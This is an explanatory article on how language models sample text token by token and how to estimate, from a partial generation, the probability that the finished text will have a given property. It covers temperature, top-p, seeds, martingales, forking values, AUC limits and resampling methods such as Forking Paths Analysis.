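# Predicting how a language model's text will turn out from a partial generation

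## How a language model generates text by sampling

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could follow. Software then picks one piece at random, in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Because the picks are random, a model can answer the same question differently each time, and a half-written answer can still end in different ways. Some endings are far more probable than others. Good estimates of those probabilities can help people stop a bad answer early or judge a model from a handful of its answers.

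### Tokens and the probability of a whole text

A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and so on. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual size at around 10,000 to 100,000. For any text it receives, the model computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The resulting numbers are positive, add up to one, and are called the *next-token distribution*.

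A language model outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and a separate operation with its own rules picks one of them. For this reason, Aboulalaâ objects to the common description of a model as predicting the best next word. A probability of 0.7 is an estimate of how often that token follows such a text, not a direct measure of whether the completed sentence is true.

Take a toy case. The text so far is "The train was", and only four tokens can follow: "late" with probability 0.60, "full" with 0.25, "early" with 0.10 and "blue" with 0.05. To get from here to the probability of a whole text, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each one taken given everything before it. This is the chain rule of probability:

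$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Suppose that after "late" the token "again" has probability 0.20, and that after "again" a special marker that ends the text has probability 0.50. Starting from "The train was", the model then produces exactly "late again" and stops with probability 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.06. The model samples the end marker in the same way as any other token, so the length of the text is random too.

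No table could hold the probability of every possible text. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Aboulalaâ counts roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens. The chain rule makes such a table unnecessary, since the probability of any one of these texts can be computed from a hundred next-token distributions.

### The sampling loop

*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes generation in a single line: the model predicts the next token, appends it and repeats. In slightly more detail:

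1. The model reads the text so far and computes the next-token distribution.
2. The software adjusts that distribution, if the settings call for it.
3. The software draws one token at random from the result.
4. The token joins the text, and the loop starts again, unless the token was the end marker or the text has hit a length limit.

Aboulalaâ compares step 3 to throwing a dart at a random point on a line of length one. The line has one piece for each token, as long as that token's probability. "Late" takes up 60% of the line, so the dart lands there most often, but four throws in ten land elsewhere. The model's knowledge of language determines the lengths of the pieces, and the throw itself is random.

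If step 2 leaves the distribution unchanged, this procedure samples whole texts with exactly the probabilities that the chain rule gives them, even though it only ever predicts one token ahead. Each randomly chosen token also becomes part of the input for later predictions. Once "blue" has been sampled, every later distribution is for text about a blue train.

The *prefix* is the prompt plus the output generated so far, and the *continuation* is the rest of the output. The probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all complete texts that begin with it (Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2023, *Arithmetic Sampling*). Each new token therefore rules out some possible texts. A *property* is anything one can judge about a finished output, such as its final answer, length, correctness or harmfulness. The *eventual probability* of a property is the probability, given a prefix and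 fixed settings, that it will hold for the finished output.

Many current models write out some reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The same loop produces it, token by token. The reasoning is part of the prefix when the model generates its answer, so a different draw early in the reasoning could have led to a different answer.

### Greedy decoding, temperature and top-p

The simplest setting for the loop is *greedy decoding*, which makes no random draw and always takes the most probable token, here "late". This does not always produce the most probable text. Suppose that no token after "late" has a probability above 0.20, while "full" ends the text at once with probability 0.90. Then "full" followed by the end marker has probability 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225, and any complete text that starts with "late" has probability at most 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. Greedy decoding still picks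 "late". It also tends to produce flat text that falls into loops, as Aboulalaâ notes, because each repetition makes the next one more probable.

*Temperature*, written $T$, reshapes the distribution before the draw. The software divides every score by $T$ before applying the softmax, which amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the total is one again:

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

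At $T=0.5$ the exponent is 2. Squaring the four probabilities in the toy case gives 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.435. Dividing by that total gives "late" a probability of 0.83. At $T=2$ the exponent is one half, and taking square roots brings the four probabilities closer together.

| Next token | Unchanged ($T=1$) | $T=0.5$ | $T=2$ | Top-p with $p=0.9$, at $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
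| late | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| full | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| early | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| blue | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |

As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and "temperature 0" is the usual name for greedy decoding in practice. At any temperature above zero, every token keeps some probability, including the thousands that make no sense in context. If these implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is nearly certain to contain at least one ($1-0.97^{500}$), and all the text after it is conditioned on that mistake.

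*Top-p sampling*, also known as nucleus sampling, removes that tail. It sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose total reaches a threshold $p$, and rescales the probabilities of those tokens. With $p=0.9$ in the toy case, "late" and "full" total only 0.85, so the method also keeps "early" and drops "blue". It keeps fewer tokens when the model is nearly certain of the next one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the method and reported that nearly all the probability at a given step sits in a "nucleus" of between one and a thousand tokens. It also found that decoding for the most probable text produced text that was too probable and less varied than human text, while sampling from the untouched distribution produced text less probable than human text. Top-p sampling falls between the two.

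As of 2026, deployed chat systems normally use temperature and top-p together, according to Aboulalaâ. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports $T=0.6$ and $p=0.95$; the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose their products' settings. These settings change the probabilities of whole texts as well as single tokens. In the toy case, changing $T$ alone moves the chance that the train is late between 43% and 83%, so a claim about how probable an ending is is hard to interpret without the settings.

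### What fixing the seed does

Computers generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the *seed*. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers and so, ideally, the same text. Fixing the seed does not, however, make the model deterministic or remove the uncertainty about how its text will turn out.

Fixing the seed does not change the model's probabilities, as a construction by Vilnis and colleagues shows. The construction divides the line from 0 to 1 into pieces for the first token, as before. It then divides each piece in proportion to the probabilities of the second token, then the third, and continues until every complete text has its own interval, whose length equals the text's probability. A random point on the line then selects an entire text, and fixing the seed amounts to using the same point every time. If the point is 0.7, the train is "full" on every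 run, because "late" covers the line from 0 to 0.60 and "full" covers it from 0.60 to 0.85. The model still gives "late" a probability of 0.60, but seeing the spread of possible texts requires using different points.

Even with a fixed seed or a temperature of 0, a model may not produce the same text twice. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* marks the seed setting as deprecated and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". The text can vary because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, measured the effect on a large open model, Qwen3-235B. At temperature 0, a thousand runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80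 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further splits followed. When the company used routines that add in the same order regardless of load, all thousand runs produced the same text.

Rounding noise matters most when no token has a probability close to 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) tracked token probabilities across repeated runs of four models and found noticeable variation for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and very little near 0 or 1. The effect can also grow as the text gets longer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes small rounding differences in early tokens that lead to different chains of thought. For someone estimating the odds of an ending, this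 noise makes the distribution that tokens are drawn from slightly uncertain, but random sampling would produce varied endings even without it.

### Resuming and branching from a prefix

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that represents each token by a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that revise them. The numbers computed along the way are the model's *activations*. An operation called attention lets the computation at one position use activations from other positions, and a mask restricts it to earlier ones. The activations at the 50th token therefore depend only on the first 50 tokens. The model computes the scores for the next token from the final layer's activations at the latest position.

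Because the activations summarize the whole text so far, they may contain information about how it will turn out. Researchers look for this information by training a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that takes activations as input and estimates a quantity such as the chance that the answer will be correct.

To avoid recomputing every activation for each new token, the software stores some of the numbers from earlier positions, known as keys and values, in the KV cache (*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, 2026). In a standard transformer, the text determines everything in this cache. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) states as a lemma that, for a fixed model and exact computation, the cache entry at each position is a function of the tokens up to that position, so all its randomness comes from the tokens. Qasim, Zhang and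 colleagues tested this on six small models in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026). They generated 30 tokens greedily with the cache and again without it, recomputing everything, and the tokens matched every time.

A researcher can therefore stop a generation after 200 tokens, keep only the prompt and those tokens, and resume a week later. Given that text, the same model will compute the same next-token distribution that it would have computed without the interruption. (On ordinary servers the match is close but not exact, because reading a prefix in one pass can change the order of the additions.) The researcher can also branch the text a hundred times from the same point, with fresh random numbers each time, and every branch is a fair sample of how the original could have continued. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) relies on the fact that later tokens never alter earlier cache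 entries, which lets one stored prefix serve many continuations. Some other designs keep a private state, information that passes from step to step without appearing in the text, so the visible prefix may not be enough to resume them.

Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can do all this, but customers of commercial services often cannot. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests that use reasoning must leave out temperature, top-p and the option to see token probabilities, and customers cannot turn reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list similar limits for Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October. A request can fail if it sets temperature or top-p, or if it supplies a half-written reply for the model to continue. The service also withholds the text of the reasoning unless the customer asks for a summary. Customers can still send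 the same prompt many times and compare the results, but branching from the middle of a chain of thought generally requires open weights or the developer's cooperation.

An observer of a half-written text thus has three questions. How likely is each possible ending? What can the observer infer about what would explain the text so far, such as a topic or a persona? Once the text is finished, how much can the observer learn about the model from that one output, given that it could have written many others?

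## The probability that a finished text will have a given property

Suppose a model is partway through a story. The text so far is "They packed their bags and left for the", and the next token is either "hotel", with probability 0.7, or "spaceship", with probability 0.3. One further draw then decides the ending, which is happy with probability 0.8 after "hotel" and 0.3 after "spaceship".

Before the first draw, the chance of a happy ending is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. After that draw it is 0.8 or 0.3, and when the story is over it is 1 or 0. A real story takes hundreds of draws, but this example has most features of the general case.

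### Definition and recursion

Let $f$ be a function that takes a finished text and returns 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it does not. The eventual probability at step $t$ is

$$q_t=\mathbb{E}\left[f(Y)\mid x_{\le t}\right]$$

where $x_{\le t}$ is the prefix and $Y$ is the finished text. The average runs over every continuation that the model could generate under fixed sampling settings, each weighted by its probability. Observers may disagree about $q_t$, but it isn't a matter of opinion: once the model, the prefix and the settings are fixed, it has one value.

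This quantity has several names. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "oracle potential" and lets $f$ return any number, such as a text's length, which makes $q_t$ an expected value rather than a probability. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) calls $q_t$ the "verdict" when the property is a correct final answer.

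In the story, 0.65 is the average of 0.8 and 0.3, weighted by the probabilities of the two tokens. This holds at every step of any text:

$$q(x_{\le t})=\sum_a p(a\mid x_{\le t})\;q(x_{\le t}\,a)$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $a$. If $a$ is the end marker, the text is finished and its value is $f$, which is either 1 or 0. In principle, one can compute $q$ by starting from all the possible endings and averaging backwards to the current prefix. This takes three small averages for the story, but it is infeasible for a real text because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length, as Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) point out in *TRACE Back from the Future*. The usual substitute is resampling: generating many continuations from the same prefix and counting how many have the property.

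### The same prefix under different settings

The value of $q$ depends on the temperature. Sampling at $T=0.5$ squares and rescales the token probabilities, which raises the probability of "hotel" from 0.7 to about 0.84. The probabilities in the draw that decides the ending change in the same way.

| | $T=1$ | $T=0.5$ | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "hotel" | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1 |
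| Happy ending after "hotel" | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Happy ending after "spaceship" | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Happy ending from the start | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1 |

Lowering the temperature can make the more likely outcome less likely. Temperature acts on single tokens, and an outcome can be likely because many unlikely tokens lead to it. For example, one token with probability 0.4 might lead to a sad ending, while three tokens with probability 0.2 each lead to a happy one. The probability of a happy ending is then 0.6 at $T=1$, about 0.43 at $T=0.5$ and zero under greedy decoding.

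In masked diffusion models, a different kind of language model that starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, the chance of success depends on both the partial output and how it is completed. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) compared completions of the same partial output with a steering technique called classifier-free guidance left on or switched off. In each of 13 tasks, with 200 prompts per task, some prompts needed the guidance to succeed, some succeeded without it, some did worse because of it and some failed either way.

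### Why an exact forecast has no predictable drift

A *martingale* is a sequence of random values in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the present value. The classic example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The eventual probability is a martingale too, and the proof takes four steps:

1. Every continuation of the prefix begins with exactly one next token (possibly the end marker), so the continuations can be sorted into groups by that token.
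2. By the chain rule, the probability of a continuation is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token.
3. Within one group, the average of $f$ is by definition the eventual probability after adding that token, $q_{t+1}$.
4. The overall average, $q_t$, is the average of the group averages, weighted by the next-token probabilities. That is the expected value of $q_{t+1}$.

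Applying this one-step result repeatedly extends it to any number of steps. If an exact forecast is 0.65 now, its average over possible continuations will still be 0.65 a hundred tokens later, though it may be far from 0.65 in any particular text. If an observer could tell that the forecast would rise on average, the present forecast would already be too low.

Rises and falls need not be equally likely. In the story, $q$ rises by 0.15 with probability 0.7 and falls by 0.35 with probability 0.3. The expected change is zero because 0.7 × 0.15 equals 0.3 × 0.35. A text that is going well will often look slightly better after each sentence and occasionally look much worse.

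The rule also holds if the observer chooses when to look, as long as the choice depends only on the text so far. This is the stopping theorem, and it requires some condition on how long the process can run. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* that a cap on output length is enough, though they study a different martingale, built from token prediction errors.

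Suppose a harmful ending has probability 0.01 at the start, and a monitor with an exact forecast $q$ raises an alarm the first time $q$ reaches 0.5. The average of $q$ at the moment of the alarm, or at the end of the text if there is none, must still be 0.01. Since $q$ is at least 0.5 at every alarm, at most 2% of texts can set one off. At least half of those texts would have ended harmfully if left alone.

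The average forecast does drift when someone selects texts by how they ended. Among the stories that end happily, "hotel" was the first draw in 86% (0.56 out of 0.65), so their average $q$ after that draw is 0.73, up from 0.65. Among the stories that end badly, the average falls to 0.50. A graph of forecasts for correct answers only will therefore tend to climb, even if every forecast was exact.

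A predictable drift in the average forecast over all texts is a sign of error. If a forecaster gave 0.4 to a large set of texts at token 100, and gives the same texts 0.5 on average at token 200, at least one of the two sets of forecasts is wrong. A lack of drift proves little, though, because a forecaster who answers 0.65 for every text at every point shows no drift and still can't tell the texts apart.

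The recursion can also serve as a training rule. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) applies it to reward models, which are networks trained to score responses. The method penalizes the difference between the scores at consecutive tokens, adjusting the earlier score while holding the later one fixed. Each score then moves toward the average of the scores that can follow it. If training adjusts both scores at once, each is pulled toward both the score before it and the score after it, so the scores are smoother but are no longer forecasts.

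### How much each token settles

For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $q$, the variance is $q(1-q)$. It is largest, at 0.25, when $q$ is one half, and zero when the outcome is certain. At the start of the story, the variance is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

The first draw moves $q$ to 0.8 or 0.3, and the variance of that move is 0.7 × 0.15² + 0.3 × 0.35² = 0.0525. The remaining variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 after "hotel" and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 after "spaceship", which averages to 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.175. The two parts add up to 0.2275, so the choice between a hotel and a spaceship settles about 23% of the uncertainty about the ending, and the final draw settles the rest.

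Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, prove the general version. They study reinforcement learning, where a model writes a long solution, receives a single reward for the answer, and the training method has to decide which tokens deserve the credit. They define the *forking value* of a position, $\nu_t$, as the variance of $q_{t+1}$ over the possible next tokens. For a property such as a correct answer, the forking values along a text add up, on average, to the variance at the start:

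$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nu_t\right]=q_0(1-q_0)$$

This follows from the martingale property. Since the average of $q_{t+1}$ is $q_t$, the variance of $q_{t+1}$ is the average of $q_{t+1}^2$ minus $q_t^2$, which is also the expected fall in $q(1-q)$ over one step. Each step therefore lowers $q(1-q)$ by that step's forking value on average, and $q(1-q)$ reaches zero by the end of the text.

This limits how many positions in a text can change $q$ by much. A position where $q$ goes from 0.5 to either 0.25 or 0.75 with equal chances has a forking value of 0.0625. The total is never more than 0.25, so a text of any length can contain, on average, at most four positions with forking values that large. In a chain of thought of several thousand tokens, nearly all the tokens must have almost no effect on whether the answer is correct.

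The limit holds only on average over texts, so the uncertainty can grow in a single text. A solution that starts with a 0.9 chance of success has a variance of 0.09. If the model then makes a doubtful step and the chance drops to 0.5, the variance rises to 0.25.

### The best that any forecaster can do

Suppose that a forecaster knows $q$ exactly for every prefix. It will still make errors, because $q$ is usually not 0 or 1. If the forecast is $p$ and the true eventual probability is $q$, the expected squared error is

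$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The second term is zero if $p=q$. Nobody who sees only the prefix can remove the first term, though someone who also knew the seed could in principle work out the finished text. In the story, the lowest possible mean squared error is 0.2275 before the first draw and 0.175 after it.

For a larger collection of prefixes, the minimum depends on how $q$ is spread. If $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of $q$ is 1/2 and the average of $q^2$ is 1/3, so the average of $q(1-q)$ is 1/6.

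Many studies instead report the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) proves that no score computed from the same input can have a higher AUC than $q$. The proof also implies that any score that puts cases in the same order as $q$ has the same AUC, so a forecaster can have the best possible AUC and still give badly wrong probabilities.

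For an even spread, the ceiling takes a few lines to derive. Draw two prefixes at random and finish each text once. The chance that exactly one of them has the property is 1/2. Ranking by $q$ gets such a pair wrong when the text with the lower $q$ has the property and the one with the higher $q$ does not. The lower of two evenly spread numbers averages 1/3 and their product averages 1/4, so the chance of this is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. That is one sixth of the mixed pairs, and the best possible AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give the formula for any spread:

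$$\mathrm{AUC}^*=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\min\{q(1-q'),\,q'(1-q)\}\right]}{2\theta(1-\theta)}$$

Here $q$ and $q'$ belong to two independently drawn prefixes, and $\theta$ is the overall share of positive cases. The formula gives 0.73 for the story after its first draw.

A medical simulation confirms the figures for an even spread and shows how much the figures differ for other spreads. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, Van Dalen (2026) generated 100,000 imaginary patients, gave each a risk score, and then drew each patient's outcome with a probability equal to that score, so the scores were perfect by construction.

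| Spread of the true probabilities | Best AUC | Lowest mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped around 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Two humps | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Even from 0 to 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Piled up near 0 and 1 | 0.93 | 0.10 |

In the first row, the highest possible AUC is 0.67, which many researchers would call poor. To judge whether a forecaster of unfinished texts that scores 0.67 could do better, one needs to know the highest possible AUC for the same prefixes. The formula from Ushio and colleagues gives this maximum if good estimates of $q$ are available. Rough estimates make it look too high, because random errors spread the estimates out more widely than the true values.

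The ceiling can be even lower when the forecaster doesn't know the right answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) derives a limit for multiple-choice tests from the fact that nothing in a model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, it gets 70% right, and one in seven of its correct answers is luck. A signal computed from its output can then predict whether an answer is correct with an AUC of at most about 0.93. This limit applies even to a finished text, unless the forecaster has an answer key.

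### Uncertainty about the next token

The usual measure of uncertainty about the next token is the *entropy* of the next-token distribution, $H=-\sum_a p_a\ln p_a$, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. Entropy is easy to compute for an open model, but it can be a poor measure of how uncertain the outcome is, because the choice of next token may not affect the ending.

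Suppose the story has reached "hotel" and the model now chooses between "big" and "large" to describe it, with probability 0.5 each. The entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two options. If the chance of a happy ending is 0.8 after either word, the choice does not change $q$. The earlier choice between "hotel" and "spaceship" had a lower entropy, 0.61, but changed $q$ by up to 0.35.

Zhao and colleagues separate the two factors by writing the forking value as a product, $\nu=C\kappa$. The *fork probability* $C$ is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ, and we can calculate it directly from the next-token distribution. The *fork consequence* $\kappa$ is half the average squared difference in $q$ between two draws that differ, and measuring it requires generating continuations. For "hotel" and "spaceship", $C$ is 0.42 and $\kappa$ is 0.125, so $\nu$ is 0.0525. For "big"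 and "large", $C$ is 0.5 but $\kappa$ is zero, so $\nu$ is also zero.

Since $\kappa$ cannot exceed one half, the forking value is at most $C/2$. It is also never larger than the entropy, so a position where the model is nearly certain can't matter much on average, though it can matter a great deal in the rare text where the unlikely token comes up. If "not" has a probability of 0.01 and would cut the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.05, the forking value is only 0.008, but the chance of success still drops that far in one text in a hundred.

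Zhao and colleagues tested how well entropy predicts which positions matter in math solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model. They branched on several next tokens at sampled positions, continued each branch and scored the answers. In solutions that ended correctly, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for half of the total forking value, and the top 20% accounted for 68%. The consequence factor was roughly flat over most of the range they could measure. It was much larger only for the most uncertain 0.25% of tokens, around two per solution, where it was about six times as large. So entropy is a useful guide to which positions matter, mostly because a token that hardly ever varies can't have much effect.

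Entropy is much less reliable within that region. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most tokens involved in planning a solution have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are planning tokens. Many of the others vary only in phrasing. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) reports somewhat better results using sudden increases in entropy instead of its level. Restarting math solutions at large increases produced about 1.36 times as many distinct final answers as restarting elsewhere. The difference is real but modest, and two different wrong answers count as distinct even though $q$ for a correct answer is the same. Entropy seems useful for deciding where to look first, but someone still has to run the continuations.

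### Stated confidence and average accuracy

A model can also write that it is 90% sure. That sentence is itself sampled text, and nothing in the sampling loop makes the number match how often the model's answers are right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a test in which six frontier models had to identify which answer a teenager wrote and state their confidence. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and barely varied between items. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident when it was right, with a correlation of 0.12. The confidence scores were a better guide to which model had produced them than to whether the answer was correct. This was one unusual task, and stated confidence can be a better guide to correctness on others.

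The wording of the request can also change the confidence a model reports. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared equivalent prompts for rating confidence in the same fixed answers and found that between 4% and 9% of the scores changed by at least 0.2.

The probability that a text will end with a particular answer is different from the probability that it will end with a correct one. For four of the nine DeepSeek errors examined in the same analysis, three fresh attempts at the question all supported the wrong answer. On a question like that, the probability of that wrong answer may be close to 1 while the probability of a correct answer is close to 0.

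Models are also poor at reporting their own sampling frequencies. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions could accurately describe how a population's answers would be distributed, but gave only a single answer when sampled repeatedly. If such a model estimates that 60% of people would choose "yes", one should not expect it to choose "yes" in 60% of its own runs.

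Stated confidence doesn't have to be a martingale either. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model judge how strongly a model's text expressed a belief before and after reasoning, on subjects such as forecasting questions and the acceptance of academic papers. Across many models and prompts, the starting belief predicted the change, and beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. This is consistent with the proof above because the expressed belief is not the exact probability of a fixed outcome, which is what the proof concerns.

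Accuracy over many questions is a different quantity again. It is the average of $q$ over the questions, taken before the model starts writing, and the average hides how $q$ is spread. One model might have a 50% chance on every question, and another might always get half of them right and always fail the other half. Both have an expected accuracy of 50%, but for the second model there is nothing left to forecast once the question is known. (The difference also affects how much a benchmark score varies between runs.)

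A forecaster of unfinished texts can also get a good overall score by recognizing easy questions, without having learned anything from what the model has written so far. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports a similar effect for AI agents of differing skill attempting many tasks. A predictor that gave every task the same difficulty still reached an AUC of 0.715 because it distinguished strong agents from weak ones. The best fit to the same data reached 0.937.

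### When the judge of the property is unreliable

So far $f$ has been a fixed rule that labels every finished text correctly. This is realistic for length or an exact numerical answer, but the label for harmfulness, tone or a happy ending usually comes from a person or another model. Weng and colleagues account for this in their definition by letting this judge return a probability between 0 and 1 for a complete text.

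Suppose the judge of the story mislabels 10% of endings at random, in both directions. The probability of the label "happy" is then $0.9q+0.1(1-q)$, or $0.1+0.8q$. It starts at 0.62 and moves to 0.74 after "hotel" or 0.34 after "spaceship". The variance of the label is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356, which now has three parts: 0.0336 from the first draw, 0.112 from the ending, and 0.09 from the judge's errors, which remains even after the story is complete.

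Random mislabeling also worsens the best scores a forecaster can achieve. With an even spread of $q$ and the same 10% error rate, the best possible AUC drops from 0.83 to 0.77, and the lowest possible mean squared error rises from 0.167 to 0.197. Ranking by $q$ is still the best strategy, so a forecaster may score worse even though it is just as good as before.

A consistent mistake is harder to notice than a random one. If the judge calls every story with a wedding in it happy, the fraction of continuations labeled happy estimates the probability that the story will contain a wedding or end happily. Generating more continuations makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it any closer to the probability of a happy ending. To find the error, someone has to read some of the finished stories and check the labels.

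## Estimating the probability by resampling the rest of the text

The direct way to estimate the probability that a finished text will have a property is resampling. The model generates $S$ continuations of the prefix, and a judge checks each finished text for the property. If $k$ of them have it, the estimate is $k/S$. This requires the ability to resume the model from the prefix, but no training or access to the model's activations.

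### The error of the count

Each continuation has the property with probability $q$, independently of the others, so the estimate is correct on average. Its standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{S}}$$

In the story from the previous section, $q$ was 0.65 at the start. With 20 continuations, the standard error is 0.107, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.44 and 0.86. With 1,000 continuations, the standard error is 0.015 and the usual range is 0.62 to 0.68. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

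Estimating the probability of a rare outcome takes many more continuations. If a harmful ending has probability 0.01, 20 continuations will all be harmless 82% of the time, and finding no harmful endings in 20 is compatible with a true probability as high as 0.14. Even 1,000 continuations will contain only about ten harmful ones, so the standard error will be nearly a third of the estimate.

To find where a text went wrong, one has to compare estimates at neighboring positions, and both are noisy. Suppose the chance of a correct answer stays at exactly 0.5 for 200 tokens. Estimates from 20 continuations per position will still differ by 0.3 or more at about 16 of the 200 steps. With 1,000 continuations per position, a difference that large practically never occurs.

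### The cost of repeating it along a text

Averaged over all positions in a text of $T$ tokens, $T/2$ tokens remain to be written, so drawing $S$ continuations from every token means generating about $ST^2/2$ tokens. Doubling the length of the text quadruples that number. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's solutions to hard math problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For a text of that size, assuming that continuations are about as long as the part they replace, the numbers of tokens to generate are roughly as follows.

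| Continuations per position | Standard error at $q=0.5$ | Tokens generated, branching at every sentence | Tokens generated, branching at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 6 million | 177 million |
| 100 | 0.05 | 30 million | 885 million |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 303 million | 8.9 billion |

A binary search can avoid most of this resampling. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search that estimates the chance of success before and after a long segment. If the two estimates are close, the search moves on; otherwise it splits the segment and repeats on each part, down to single tokens. It can miss important tokens when a rise and an equal fall within one segment cancel out. It finds all of them if the chance of success moves in roughly one direction over the whole text.

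The report illustrates these "pivotal tokens" with a math solution by GPT-4o, estimating the chance of success after each token from 529 continuations. The chance started at 0.31 and rose sharply when the model wrote "negative", a token with probability 0.31, instead of the more likely "product". It fell again soon afterwards when the model wrote "(a", which had probability 0.12. Many other tokens in the solution were just as improbable but made no difference. Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In another example, two ways of clearing the fractions from an equation were equally valid, but the model was more likely to finish correctly after one of them.

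### Forking Paths Analysis

In December 2024, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues proposed the Forking Tokens Hypothesis in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*: replacing a single token with another that the model could easily have chosen can drastically change the rest of the text. Their example is the choice between "hotel" and "spaceship". A *forking point* is a position where the probability of some eventual outcome changes abruptly.

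Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, has four steps:

1. The model writes one response by greedy decoding. This is the *base path*.
2. At each position, the researcher lists the tokens that had a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten.
3. For each of these tokens, the model generates 30 continuations from the base path up to that position plus the token.
4. A second model reads the final answer from each finished text.

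The answers after token $w$ at position $t$ give an outcome distribution $o_{t,w}$, such as 80% "A" and 20% "B". Weighting these by the probabilities of the tokens gives the distribution for the position:

$$o_t=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\;o_{t,w}$$

This method uses the recursion from the previous section, with estimates in place of exact values. The model gives exact token probabilities, so only the sampled continuations add noise. For the story, 30 continuations after "hotel" and 30 after "spaceship" estimate the chance of a happy ending with a standard error of 0.057. Sixty ordinary continuations would have a standard error of 0.062 and would not guarantee a good estimate for each branch. The drawback is that the 5% cutoff excludes rare tokens, even ones that would ruin a solution.

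Bigelow and colleagues then applied two statistical tests. The first, *change-point detection*, looks for abrupt changes along the base path. It reduces each $o_t$ to a single number, its distance from the starting distribution, and fits the resulting curve with straight segments separated by jumps. The fit is Bayesian, so it assigns a probability to each possible number and location of jumps. The researchers counted a text as having a change point if at least one jump was more than nine times as probable as none. Reducing the distribution to one number can hide a change, because two different wrong answers may be equally far from the starting distribution. The test also tended to find false jumps in curves that barely moved, so the researchers had to adjust its noise settings.

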